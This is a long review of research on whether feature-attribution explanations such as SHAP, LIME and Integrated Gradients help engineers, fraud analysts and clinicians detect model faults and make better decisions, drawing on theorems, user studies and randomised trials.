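Kancharla recommends Integrated Gradients for debugging, but judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words plausibly influenced the prediction, even though a faithful attribution can look absurd. The results also come from labelling short reviews, so they offer little guidance to an engineer who runs a chatbot, where the model makes a separate prediction for every word or fragment it writes.

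### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Engineers often use attributions to answer what-if questions. If vibration has a large positive attribution, they may assume that more vibration would raise the output. If temperature has an attribution of zero, they may assume that the output doesn't depend on it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that neither conclusion follows.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the output and the average output. (*The Attribution Impossibility* uses "complete" differently.) It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

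Suppose a model's only input is vibration, its output for pump 7 is 0.60 and its average output is 0.10. Any complete method must attribute the 0.50 difference to vibration, whatever the model does around pump 7's reading. One model's output might be rising at that reading, while another's might have peaked at a lower reading and be falling. The attribution is the same for both, so the engineer can't use it to tell which model is running. If the output for pump 7 equals the average, vibration's attribution is zero, even if the slightest change in vibration would raise or lower the output.

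The full result extends this to many inputs. For any behaviour near the case and any attribution value, there is a model that has both, provided that the class of models is flexible enough to vary elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks are. Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence as a test with two possible conclusions, such as "rising" and "falling". They take the engineer's lowest success rate on any rising model and the lowest on any falling model, and show that the two rates can't add up to more than 1, which is the total the engineer would get by tossing a coin.

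This is a worst-case result, and the models in the proof were constructed for the purpose. Attributions might work better on models trained in the usual way, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved each feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the attributions could have predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

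These questions favour LIME and gradients, which are designed to describe small changes. SHAP's value correctly describes how far an output is from average, so it still suits an engineer who wants to know that. But people also read it as the effect of changing an input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival.

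*Sum-of-Parts* also objects that the theorem's conclusion, that a simple summary can't capture a complicated model, is not very surprising. It argues that its own result about simple functions with correlated features is more worrying. But Bilodeau and colleagues studied simple cases too. In a family of one-input curves too simple for the main theorem, they found that a complete and linear attribution had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves.

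If the model is linear, the standard methods recover its behaviour exactly, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. For anything larger, the engineer can change the input and run the model again, which requires no theory of explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the output can't change faster than the inputs. To detect whether a 5% change in ten features together can move the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of such cases with no false alarms. For a single feature, the same formula gives 92% after five runs. Checking whether pump 7's score would fall with slightly less vibration therefore takes only a few runs, and there is little reason to infer the answer from a SHAP chart.

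### How data scientists read the charts

A correct attribution is useful only if the person reading it understands it. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people earned over $50,000. They had planted six problems in the data or the set-up. Five participants used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which is built from one curve per input so that people can read it directly.

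On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Only 3 of the 11 saw that two columns held the same information about education. One noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names. Four noticed that the model's predictions jumped at age 38, which happened because the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38. One SHAP user ran extra checks and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" The chart showed the model's behavior accurately, and the extra checks agreed with it because they used the same faulty data.

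Participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several said they trusted the tools partly because they were public and popular. The study shows that having a correct chart on the screen was often not enough, but it had no group without a tool, so it can't show whether SHAP helped or hindered.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, some participants saw deliberately wrong charts, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less likely to consider it ready to deploy, and few in any group voiced suspicions about it. GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users did.

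In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) later made the missing comparison by randomly assigning 119 practitioners to work with or without explanation tools on the same income data. Those with ready-made charts from SHAP or a GAM spent a fifth as long on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools that let people edit inputs and explore what-if questions didn't solve the problem and took more mental effort.

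Kaur and colleagues explain this as satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. This was easy to do because each question offered wrong answers that looked right on the charts or fitted common beliefs about income. The control group also had some code for feature importance and hints about where to find more, but they had to produce most of the output themselves. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that ready-made charts can replace thinking, but weaker evidence that the information in them is harmful.

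Experience may not be much protection. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists using SHAP to explore a dataset of *Titanic* passengers. Novices let the charts guide them, while experts began with their own hypotheses and consulted SHAP selectively. On ten questions about the data and model, novices scored 80.9% and experts 74.2%. With so few people and such varied scores, that gap could easily be chance. Naqvi and colleagues attribute it to working style, since the novices had studied every chart and the experts had skimmed. Close reading of SHAP charts helped on the quiz, but it isn't quite the skill an engineer needs when the underlying data is wrong.

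### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

The case for using feature attributions to debug models draws heavily on examples where they exposed a shortcut. "Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, used it to show that an image classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. The attribution for a single image made obvious a problem that a high accuracy score would have hidden.

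Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal a spurious correlation when the engineer doesn't know what to look for. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a signal that identified one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that the faulty models relied on the signal, they added it to new images. This changed the prediction to the planted class more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for clean models.

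The team tested four gradient-based attribution methods, but not SHAP or LIME, and compared the heatmaps on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. When an X-ray of a hand contained the tag, the faulty model's heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against a perfect map of the tag. So the methods could confirm a visible fault that someone already suspected, but they struggled with the blur even when someone suspected it.

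They also gave false alarms. Clean models produced heatmaps that matched the tag with scores of 0.46 to 0.61 on the same X-rays, even though those models didn't rely on it. An engineer who sees a highlighted tag should therefore remove it and rerun the model before concluding that the model relies on the tag.

An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may only look at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty model's heatmaps for such X-rays with the clean model's, and concluded that an engineer couldn't reliably detect the fault from them. The heatmaps did differ, though. For three of the four methods, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak. But an engineer rarely has a clean version of the model for comparison, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the X-ray.

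They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. For a faulty model, the median was 4 with no explanation and 3 with gradient heatmaps, whether or not participants knew that there might be a planted signal. The heatmaps helped, but a rating of 3 is only neutral. The only group that clearly rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2, had been warned about a possible planted signal and used TCAV, a concept-based method that tests only for concepts the user has named in advance.

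*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown signals after all, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation method on this task. The disagreement is partly about measurement, because a score can detect a difference between two sets of explanations that a person would miss. Detecting such a difference would be useful in an automated check but wouldn't help someone looking at heatmaps.

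The most encouraging experiment with professionals is EXMOS, by Bhattacharya and colleagues, which *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes in detail. Seventy healthcare professionals tried to improve a prediction model by changing its training data and retraining it. One group had a dashboard showing the data's distributions and quality problems. Another had one showing SHAP-based importance scores and simple rules that approximated the model's behaviour. A third group had both dashboards and improved the model's accuracy significantly more than either of the others.

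This is better evidence than a survey, because the outcome was a measurably better model and the participants knew the subject. But we can't tell from the study whether SHAP helps on its own, because the group with only the model dashboard came last and no group worked without explanations. Kenny and colleagues also note that the differences between the groups were small.

They then repeated the task with 14 AI models to see whether AI could replace the healthcare professionals in such tests. Twelve models ranked the three dashboards in an order that correlated positively with the human results. However, with only three dashboards, a random order has an even chance of doing that, and only five models agreed with the human results clearly enough to rule out a correlation of zero.

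The planted ages help explain the combined dashboard's advantage. A SHAP chart can show that the model's predictions jump at age 38, but a count of ages in the data would show the cause, which is that far too many high earners are exactly 38.

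## Testing explanations with fraud analysts

Unlike a data scientist debugging a model, a fraud analyst can't retrain the model or search its training data. The analyst spends about a minute deciding whether an order is genuine. If feature attributions help with this decision, the merchant should lose less money or the analyst should finish sooner. Researchers at several universities and Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, have tested this in two experiments with the same three professional analysts and real orders from a large online merchant. The experiments led to very different conclusions.

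### How the merchant screens orders

The merchant's model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It gives every order a risk score from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approves orders that score below 500 (82.1% of orders) and rejects those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the orders in between, plus some that the merchant's own rules flag, so they mostly see ambiguous orders with scores in a fairly narrow range.

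For each order, an analyst can look up the addresses, the items, the customer's device and location, and the history of the card or account. The model uses more than 100 features of this kind. In both experiments, an explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, with those that pushed the score towards fraud in red and those that pushed it away in green. Three methods produced these lists: LIME; TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree-based models; and TreeInterpreter, which adds up how the prediction changes at each split in the trees.

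### The first experiment

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) took 1,300 orders from the review band and resampled them so that half were fraudulent. The analysts judged 200 orders from the data alone, then 200 with the model's score added, and finally 900 with the score and an explanation, 300 for each explanation method.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Genuine orders blocked | Seconds per order |
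|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The analysts were slowest and most accurate with the data alone. With the score, they were 15 seconds faster per order but 11 percentage points less accurate, which made them about as accurate as someone who approved everything. Explanations recovered between 5.5 and 8.7 of those points.

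The time savings over data alone were statistically significant. The fall in accuracy was significant at the 10% level that Jesus and colleagues had chosen, but not at the more usual 5%, and the recovery with explanations wasn't significant at either level. A merchant could reasonably conclude that the score makes analysts faster and may make them careless, and that explanations might restore some of the lost accuracy.

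The analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster. Its lists drew on only 34 of 111 features, and one feature appeared in 89.7% of the lists, too often to help much in distinguishing one order from another.

### Counting mistakes in dollars

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, but a merchant would much rather block a cheap genuine order than ship an expensive item to a thief. For their follow-up, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, therefore used percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions:

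$$\text{PDR}=\frac{\sum_{i\in B}(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v_i+\sum_{i\in M}(-\alpha)\,v_i}{\sum_{i\in G}(1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of order $i$, $B$ is the set of genuine orders that the analyst blocked, $M$ is the set of frauds that the analyst missed, and $G$ is the set of all genuine orders. The other symbols are the merchant's costs and benefits:

- $\lambda=3$ is the customer's expected future business, as a multiple of this order. A genuine order of 100 dollars is therefore worth 400.
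- $\beta=0.5$ is the chance that blocking a genuine order loses the sale. Some customers simply pay another way.
- $\delta=0.1$ is the chance that it loses the customer for good.
- $\alpha=-3$ is the effect of a missed fraud. The merchant loses the item, refunds the cardholder, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud.

(The published formula has $+\alpha$ in the numerator. Since $\alpha$ is negative, the sign has to be reversed for a missed fraud to increase regret.)

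Suppose an analyst reviews four genuine orders and one fraudulent one, each for 100 dollars. The possible revenue is 4 × 100 × (1 + 3) = 1,600 dollars. Blocking one genuine order costs 100 × (0.5 + 0.1 × 3) = 80 dollars, so regret is 80/1,600 = 5%. Missing the fraud costs 300 dollars, so regret is 300/1,600 = 18.75%, although the analyst's accuracy is 80% in both cases.

These parameters also imply that an analyst should block an order once the probability of fraud exceeds 0.8/(0.8 + 3), or about 21%, because blocking then has the lower expected cost. Maximising accuracy alone would mean blocking only above 50%, so an analyst who did exactly what the merchant wanted could look inaccurate.

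Amarasinghe and colleagues set the parameters by analysing data and consulting the analysts after the experiment. This could have let them choose convenient values, but they report that their findings held when they varied the parameters.

### The follow-up experiment

The follow-up used the same merchant and analysts but different orders. About 15% of these orders were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work. Analysts could now escalate a doubtful order to a senior colleague, as they can in the live system. The researchers assumed that the colleague would always be right and would take an extra 600 seconds.

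They also added two placebo explanations, which looked like the real ones but had no useful content. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or the last two digits of the IP address. If the placebos worked as well as TreeSHAP, any benefit would have come from seeing an explanation, not from its content. Each of the seven arms had 500 orders.

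| What the analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
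| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

This time the score helped analysts, who were 28 seconds faster and 5.6 points more accurate with it, although their regret hardly changed. Explanations didn't significantly improve regret, accuracy or the escalation rate. TreeSHAP slowed analysts by 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by 14, compared with the score alone. Random features did about as well as any of the real explanations.

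LIME had the best accuracy of all seven arms and the worst regret. Approving every order would have given an accuracy of about 85%, better than the analysts achieved in any arm. If fraudulent and genuine orders were worth the same on average, that policy would also have produced a regret of about 13%, worse than in any arm. So the analysts' reviews were useful, but their accuracy didn't show it.

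The times also need care because they include an assumed ten minutes for each escalation. Escalations added 35 seconds to the average when analysts had only the data (5.9% of orders at 600 seconds each) and 13 seconds when they also had the score. Without this penalty, the averages would be roughly 44 and 38 seconds, so most of the saving from the score came from fewer escalations, and its size depends on a guess about how long the senior colleague takes. Excluding the penalty, the averages were about 48 seconds with TreeSHAP and 49 with random features, so analysts seem to have spent as long on a random list as on a real one.

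The analysts' confidence followed a different pattern from their results. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with data only, 24% with the score, and over 10 points more with explanations. They also rated the available information higher when they had explanations, so a merchant that surveyed them would have concluded that the explanations were working. With the placebos, confidence fell back to about the level for the score alone, and ratings of the information fell below those for the raw data. The analysts could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, but their decisions were about as good with either.

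### Which design changes mattered

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to their more realistic design. This is plausible, but they changed the fraud rate, performance measure, choice of actions and sample size all at once, so the experiments can't show which change was responsible. They also describe the accuracy gain from explanations in the first experiment as statistically significant, but it wasn't in the tests that Jesus and colleagues ran. The reversal is therefore smaller for explanations than for the score.

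Some of the effect of the fraud rate is arithmetic. If the analysts in the first experiment had made errors at the same rates with 15% fraud instead of 50%, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data only, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations, so the data-only arm would have lost its lead. Analysts with explanations blocked fewer genuine orders but also caught less fraud, and that combination improves accuracy when most orders are genuine.

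The score would still have come last. It also comes last if we convert those error rates to regret and assume that fraudulent and genuine orders have equal value (13.8%, compared with 11.6% for data only). So neither the fraud rate's effect on the calculation nor the new measure can explain why the score hurt in one experiment and helped in the other.

The fraud rate may also have changed how the analysts behaved. As experienced users of the system, they would have learned that most orders in the review band are genuine. In the resampled data, half of those orders were fraudulent, so a score that normally justified approval no longer did. Analysts who trusted their experience would have approved too much fraud, and with the score on screen they caught only a quarter of it. This is a guess, since nobody has varied the fraud rate while keeping everything else fixed. The drop in the first experiment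 could also be due to chance, because it was measured on 200 orders per arm and was only just significant at the 10% level.

The placebos made the biggest difference to what researchers could conclude about explanations. The first experiment could not show whether analysts did better with explanations because of the content, because any list of features makes people look again, or because they had already practised on 400 orders. In the follow-up, the random features matched the real explanations on regret, which leaves little reason to credit the content.

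### How much three analysts can show

Three people is a very small sample, although they were all the analysts available for this merchant's system. The researchers randomly assigned orders, not people, to the arms. The differences in speed held up in a regression that controlled for the analyst and the order's value, so they don't come from one unusually slow person. The study can't show that analysts elsewhere would react the same way.

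The stages also ran in a fixed order, with data first, then the score, then the explanations, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they reached the placebos. This would make TreeSHAP look slow compared with random features. But practice should also have given every explanation an advantage over the score alone, and none did better.

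The null result is imprecise because, with 15% fraud, each arm had only about 75 fraudulent orders. Analysts caught roughly 37 of them with the score and 29 with TreeSHAP, a gap that could be due to chance but would be expensive if it were real. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reanalyses the decisions and gives 90% intervals for regret of 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone, 7.8% to 11.6% with TreeSHAP and 8.7% to 14.5% with LIME. Given these intervals, an explanation could reduce regret by a point or two, or increase it by more.

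Their reanalysis also suggests that LIME happened to be tested on harder orders. Each arm had different orders, and the model's decisions alone had a regret of 16.4% on the LIME orders but only 10.2% on the TreeInterpreter orders. The analysts improved on the model by nearly five points in the LIME arm and hardly at all in the TreeInterpreter arm. The intervals are wide here as well, but LIME's 11.6% regret is still poor evidence that it is the worst of the three methods.

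The analysts pointed out another difference from their job. At work they get feedback and improve, whereas in the experiment they never learned how they were doing. An explanation that teaches people something over several months would not show its value in this kind of test.

### What the analysts wanted instead

In interviews afterwards, the analysts said they wanted more context for the highlighted features, such as how these compared with past decisions, so that they could learn when to trust them. They also wanted the interface to use the explanations to make the relevant information more prominent, instead of adding one more thing to read.

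A theoretical result supports taking the second request seriously. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove that an explanation calculated from the input data and the model's prediction can't improve the decisions of an ideal decision-maker who already has both, because it adds no information. Such an explanation can help only people who don't use all the information they have, such as an analyst with a minute to review more than 100 features. To be useful to them, it must save attention, but a list shown in addition to the full order first takes attention to read.

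Martin and colleagues studied this with simulated analysts, which were random forests trained to detect fraud from the information the real analysts had seen. They found no significant benefit from any explanation. They then removed the order data, leaving only the score and the six-feature list. Regret rose from 7.1% to 7.2% for TreeInterpreter, from 8.1% to 9.7% for TreeSHAP, and from 10.3% to 15.2% for LIME. Only LIME's increase was statistically significant.

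A shorter screen might therefore save time without losing much information. But the three analysts in Martin and colleagues' study rated all the features as similarly important for recognising a genuine order. Clearing a customer may require checking that nothing is wrong anywhere, and most of the orders they review are genuine. It might be safer to put six features at the top and leave the rest one click away, though nobody has tested this layout on these analysts.

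### Evidence from other settings

There doesn't seem to be a published replication with professional fraud analysts at another merchant. The most similar study, which predates both experiments, is *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) by Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, one of whom worked at the Dutch bank Rabobank. Its 159 participants knew the basics of explainable machine learning and worked with simplified alerts. In one experiment, 102 students judged whether a model was right that a person earned over $50,000. They were correct 59% of the time before they saw a SHAP explanation and 61% afterwards, and a further test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points. This result agrees with the follow-up, though students guessing incomes differ greatly from analysts stopping payments.

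Study design also affects the measured benefit of explanations outside fraud detection. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles and found that explanations improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations over AI advice alone. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in those with a low risk. Haag left out experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, as they did in both fraud experiments, because practice carries over from one condition to the next.

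A newer system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, is closer to what analysts might want. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe a live model that looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. TreeSHAP identifies the ten features that contributed most to an alert, and a language model turns them into a short written explanation for the analyst. Analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts as mules, up from 61% under the bank's old rules. The number of alerts also rose, from 211 to 302 a month, so confirmed mules increased from about 130 to about 270 a month.

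The result is impressive for the whole system, but the bank replaced its detection method and added the written accounts at the same time, so a better model could explain all of the gain. The evidence for the accounts themselves is feedback from analysts, who found them less tiring than SHAP charts. That feedback may not mean the accounts improve decisions, because the merchant's analysts also liked explanations that didn't improve theirs.

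Another problem with the bank's measure is that the analysts who read the explanations also confirm the alerts. A persuasive explanation could raise the confirmation rate by leading them to confirm alerts about innocent customers. The bank could check for this by withholding explanations from a random half of alerts and comparing the analysts' decisions in both halves with what investigators later establish.

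## How explanations change decisions in medicine and in the laboratory

Medical studies have involved far more people than the fraud experiments, which depended on three analysts. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals who worked with AI, each with at least 30 participants. Thirteen of the studies tested whether explanations changed performance, usually measured as the share of correct decisions. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

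### Why the medical results differ

How often the AI was wrong is probably part of the answer. In three of the studies, explanations persuaded clinicians to accept wrong advice more often, but two of those three are also among the five in which explanations helped overall.

Some arithmetic shows how. In a yes-or-no task, suppose the AI is right with probability $p$, and an explanation raises the rate at which people follow right advice by $a$ points and wrong advice by $b$ points. Their accuracy then changes by

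$$p\,a-(1-p)\,b$$

If an explanation makes people follow all advice 10 points more often, their accuracy rises 6 points with a system that is right 80% of the time and falls 2 points with one that is right 40% of the time. Two researchers could test the same explanation and reach opposite conclusions because one included more AI errors. In 12 of the 45 studies, the researchers wrote the AI's advice themselves, so they also chose its error rate. One of the two studies that found harm gave optometrists ambiguous outputs.

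The results divide less clearly by expertise. In one study of chest X-rays, physicians who weren't specialists in reading them benefited from correct advice with an explanation. In another chest X-ray study, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not non-experts. In a third study, on neurology, the experts who found explanations useful performed worse. The kind of explanation may matter too. One study found that explanations of the particular case worked better than descriptions of the whole model, but two studies that compared different case-level explanations found no difference between them.

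Thirteen studies are too few to settle this, especially since Jackson and colleagues counted as an explanation anything the original researchers described as explaining the AI. A tally also hides the size of each effect. A study too small to detect a real benefit counts as "no effect", just like a large one that rules the benefit out.

### A trial with a deliberately biased model

One of the six "no effect" studies is a randomised trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in JAMA in 2023. Unlike most of the others, it tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased.

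The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. On two cases without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. They then judged six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced the model.

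| Change from 73.0%, in points (95% interval) | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model hurt far more than the standard model helped, and heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost. That recovery wasn't statistically significant, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps might have made things slightly worse or undone more than half of the damage. A hospital couldn't rely on them as a safeguard, but the trial doesn't rule out a useful effect.

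The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives an example that suggests why the explanations helped so little. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Jabbour said that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". Catching this error required noticing that the highlighted area was bone, connecting this with age and concluding that the prediction was not based on the lungs.

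### Newer trials with clinicians

The clinicians in that trial took part in 2022 and early 2023, when explanations from medical AI were usually heatmaps. Language models can now give a diagnosis with written reasons, so the reader doesn't have to interpret coloured patches. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists, who averaged nearly 14 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short text and one or two scans. One group worked alone. The others received from GPT-4 either a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

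Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. The 7.2-point gain was barely significant (p = 0.040) and was no longer significant after adjusting for the radiologists' experience and background (p = 0.081). Radiologists who saw the list of five did no better than those who worked alone.

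The formats changed GPT-4's advice as well as how it was explained, so some of the 7.2 points could come from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list and only the first item counted. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. When they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. Most of those cases were easy, which left little room for an explanation to help.

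The radiologists' responses to errors are also a reason for caution. They accepted 30.4% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw its reasoning, about the same as with a bare diagnosis (25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct). When they saw the list of plausible alternatives, they accepted 63% to 80%. The list seems to have kept them from considering diagnoses that weren't on it. Showing the reasoning avoided that problem, but there is little sign that it helped radiologists reject wrong advice more often.

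He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, studied a tool that has recommended insulin doses at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai since December 2022. Clinicians can click on a dose to see the ten factors that influenced it most. In the study, eight clinicians chose doses for 40 past patients, first alone, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 with the recommendation, and 0.89 with the explanation as well. The overall improvement was significant, but the part that came from adding the explanation wasn't. Their confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 to 7.8 with the recommendation and 8.5 with the explanation. All eight judged the same cases under the three conditions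 in the same order, at least a week apart, so practice may account for some of the gain.

For ten cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with shuffled ones that made no medical sense. The tool's benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, most of all for junior clinicians, who had gained the most from genuine explanations. The people who most need explanations may therefore be the least able to recognise bad ones. In the fraud experiments, by contrast, random explanations did about as well as real ones.

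The way the team improved the explanations could also hide errors in the dosing model. Doctors reviewed early versions and pointed out items that contradicted medical knowledge, such as a rise in blood glucose that appeared to lower the recommended dose. The engineers then added penalties to the explanation method to make such items less common. The share of items that experts judged correct in every respect rose from 52.5% to 74.3%, but the dosing model did not change. If the model does respond to glucose in the wrong direction, the new explanation is less faithful than the old one, and clinicians no longer see a sign of the error.

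### Validation as an alternative

Two years before the JAMA trial, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that hospitals expected too much of explanations. Advocates hoped explanations would earn clinicians' trust and make AI decisions transparent. Ghassemi and colleagues thought existing methods were unlikely to do this for decisions about individual patients, and that thorough validation was a more direct way to achieve the same goals. Validation means measuring the model's accuracy on patients who weren't in its training data, both at the hospitals that supplied that data and elsewhere.

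*Beware explanations from AI in health care* notes that many AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration use models that nobody can read directly, so a rule requiring explanations would in practice mean post-hoc ones. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* warns that clinicians find it hard not to read an explanation causally, which can strengthen the preference for familiar reasons seen in the hospital studies. It recommends validation together with impact studies, which measure whether a model improves doctors' and patients' decisions. *To explain or not to explain?* weighs both sides and adds that clinicians sometimes disagree on the right answer, which makes it very hard to specify an adequate explanation.

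The JAMA trial supports this position fairly well. A validator who compared the model's accuracy for patients over and under 80 would have found the pneumonia bias without a heatmap. Validation results are also closer to the information the Dutch clinicians asked for in the earlier interviews, such as which patients the model had learned from. But the validator has to think of checking age, and even a careful validator could miss a bias that depends on an unrecorded feature, such as the make of X-ray machine.

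Defenders of explanations have two main replies. One is that good validation results don't keep a clinician in control, because they offer no way to question the output for an individual patient. This is a real gap. If a model is right for 90% of patients, the validation report doesn't identify the 10% for whom it is wrong. An explanation fills the gap only if clinicians can use it to recognise those patients, and in the JAMA trial they mostly couldn't. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026), an editorial otherwise sympathetic to explanations, makes the related point that a persuasive explanation may be little evidence that the prediction is dependable.

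The other reply is that an accurate model may not lead to accurate care. Clinicians may ignore or misuse a model they don't understand, so patients might do better with a slightly less accurate model that clinicians can follow. This is plausible, and an impact study could test it for any particular pair of models. But it mainly supports using models that people can read directly, and gives less reason to add a post-hoc explanation to a model they can't read.

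### Explanations written by language models

In laboratory experiments, researchers can control how often the AI is right, so these experiments are better suited to testing whether written explanations help people recognise its mistakes. Several experiments from 2026 produced different results.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles each and paid them according to how many they solved. Each puzzle asked for the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Participants answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either text from a language model or a heatmap. Accuracy rose significantly after they saw the AI's answer, from 37.0% to 49.8%, and did not detectably change after the explanation (48.8%, p = 0.960). Confidence barely changed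 after the answer but rose after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 (p = 0.010).

In a second experiment with similar puzzles, 100 people worked in five groups, and the AI was right exactly 60% of the time. One group worked alone and got 24.6% right. The other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or probabilities. They got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, with no significant differences between them. When the AI was wrong, people with written explanations still found the right solution to 16.2% of the puzzles, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. The differences in these recovery rates narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), but it is worrying that written explanations may make it harder for people to recover from the AI's errors.

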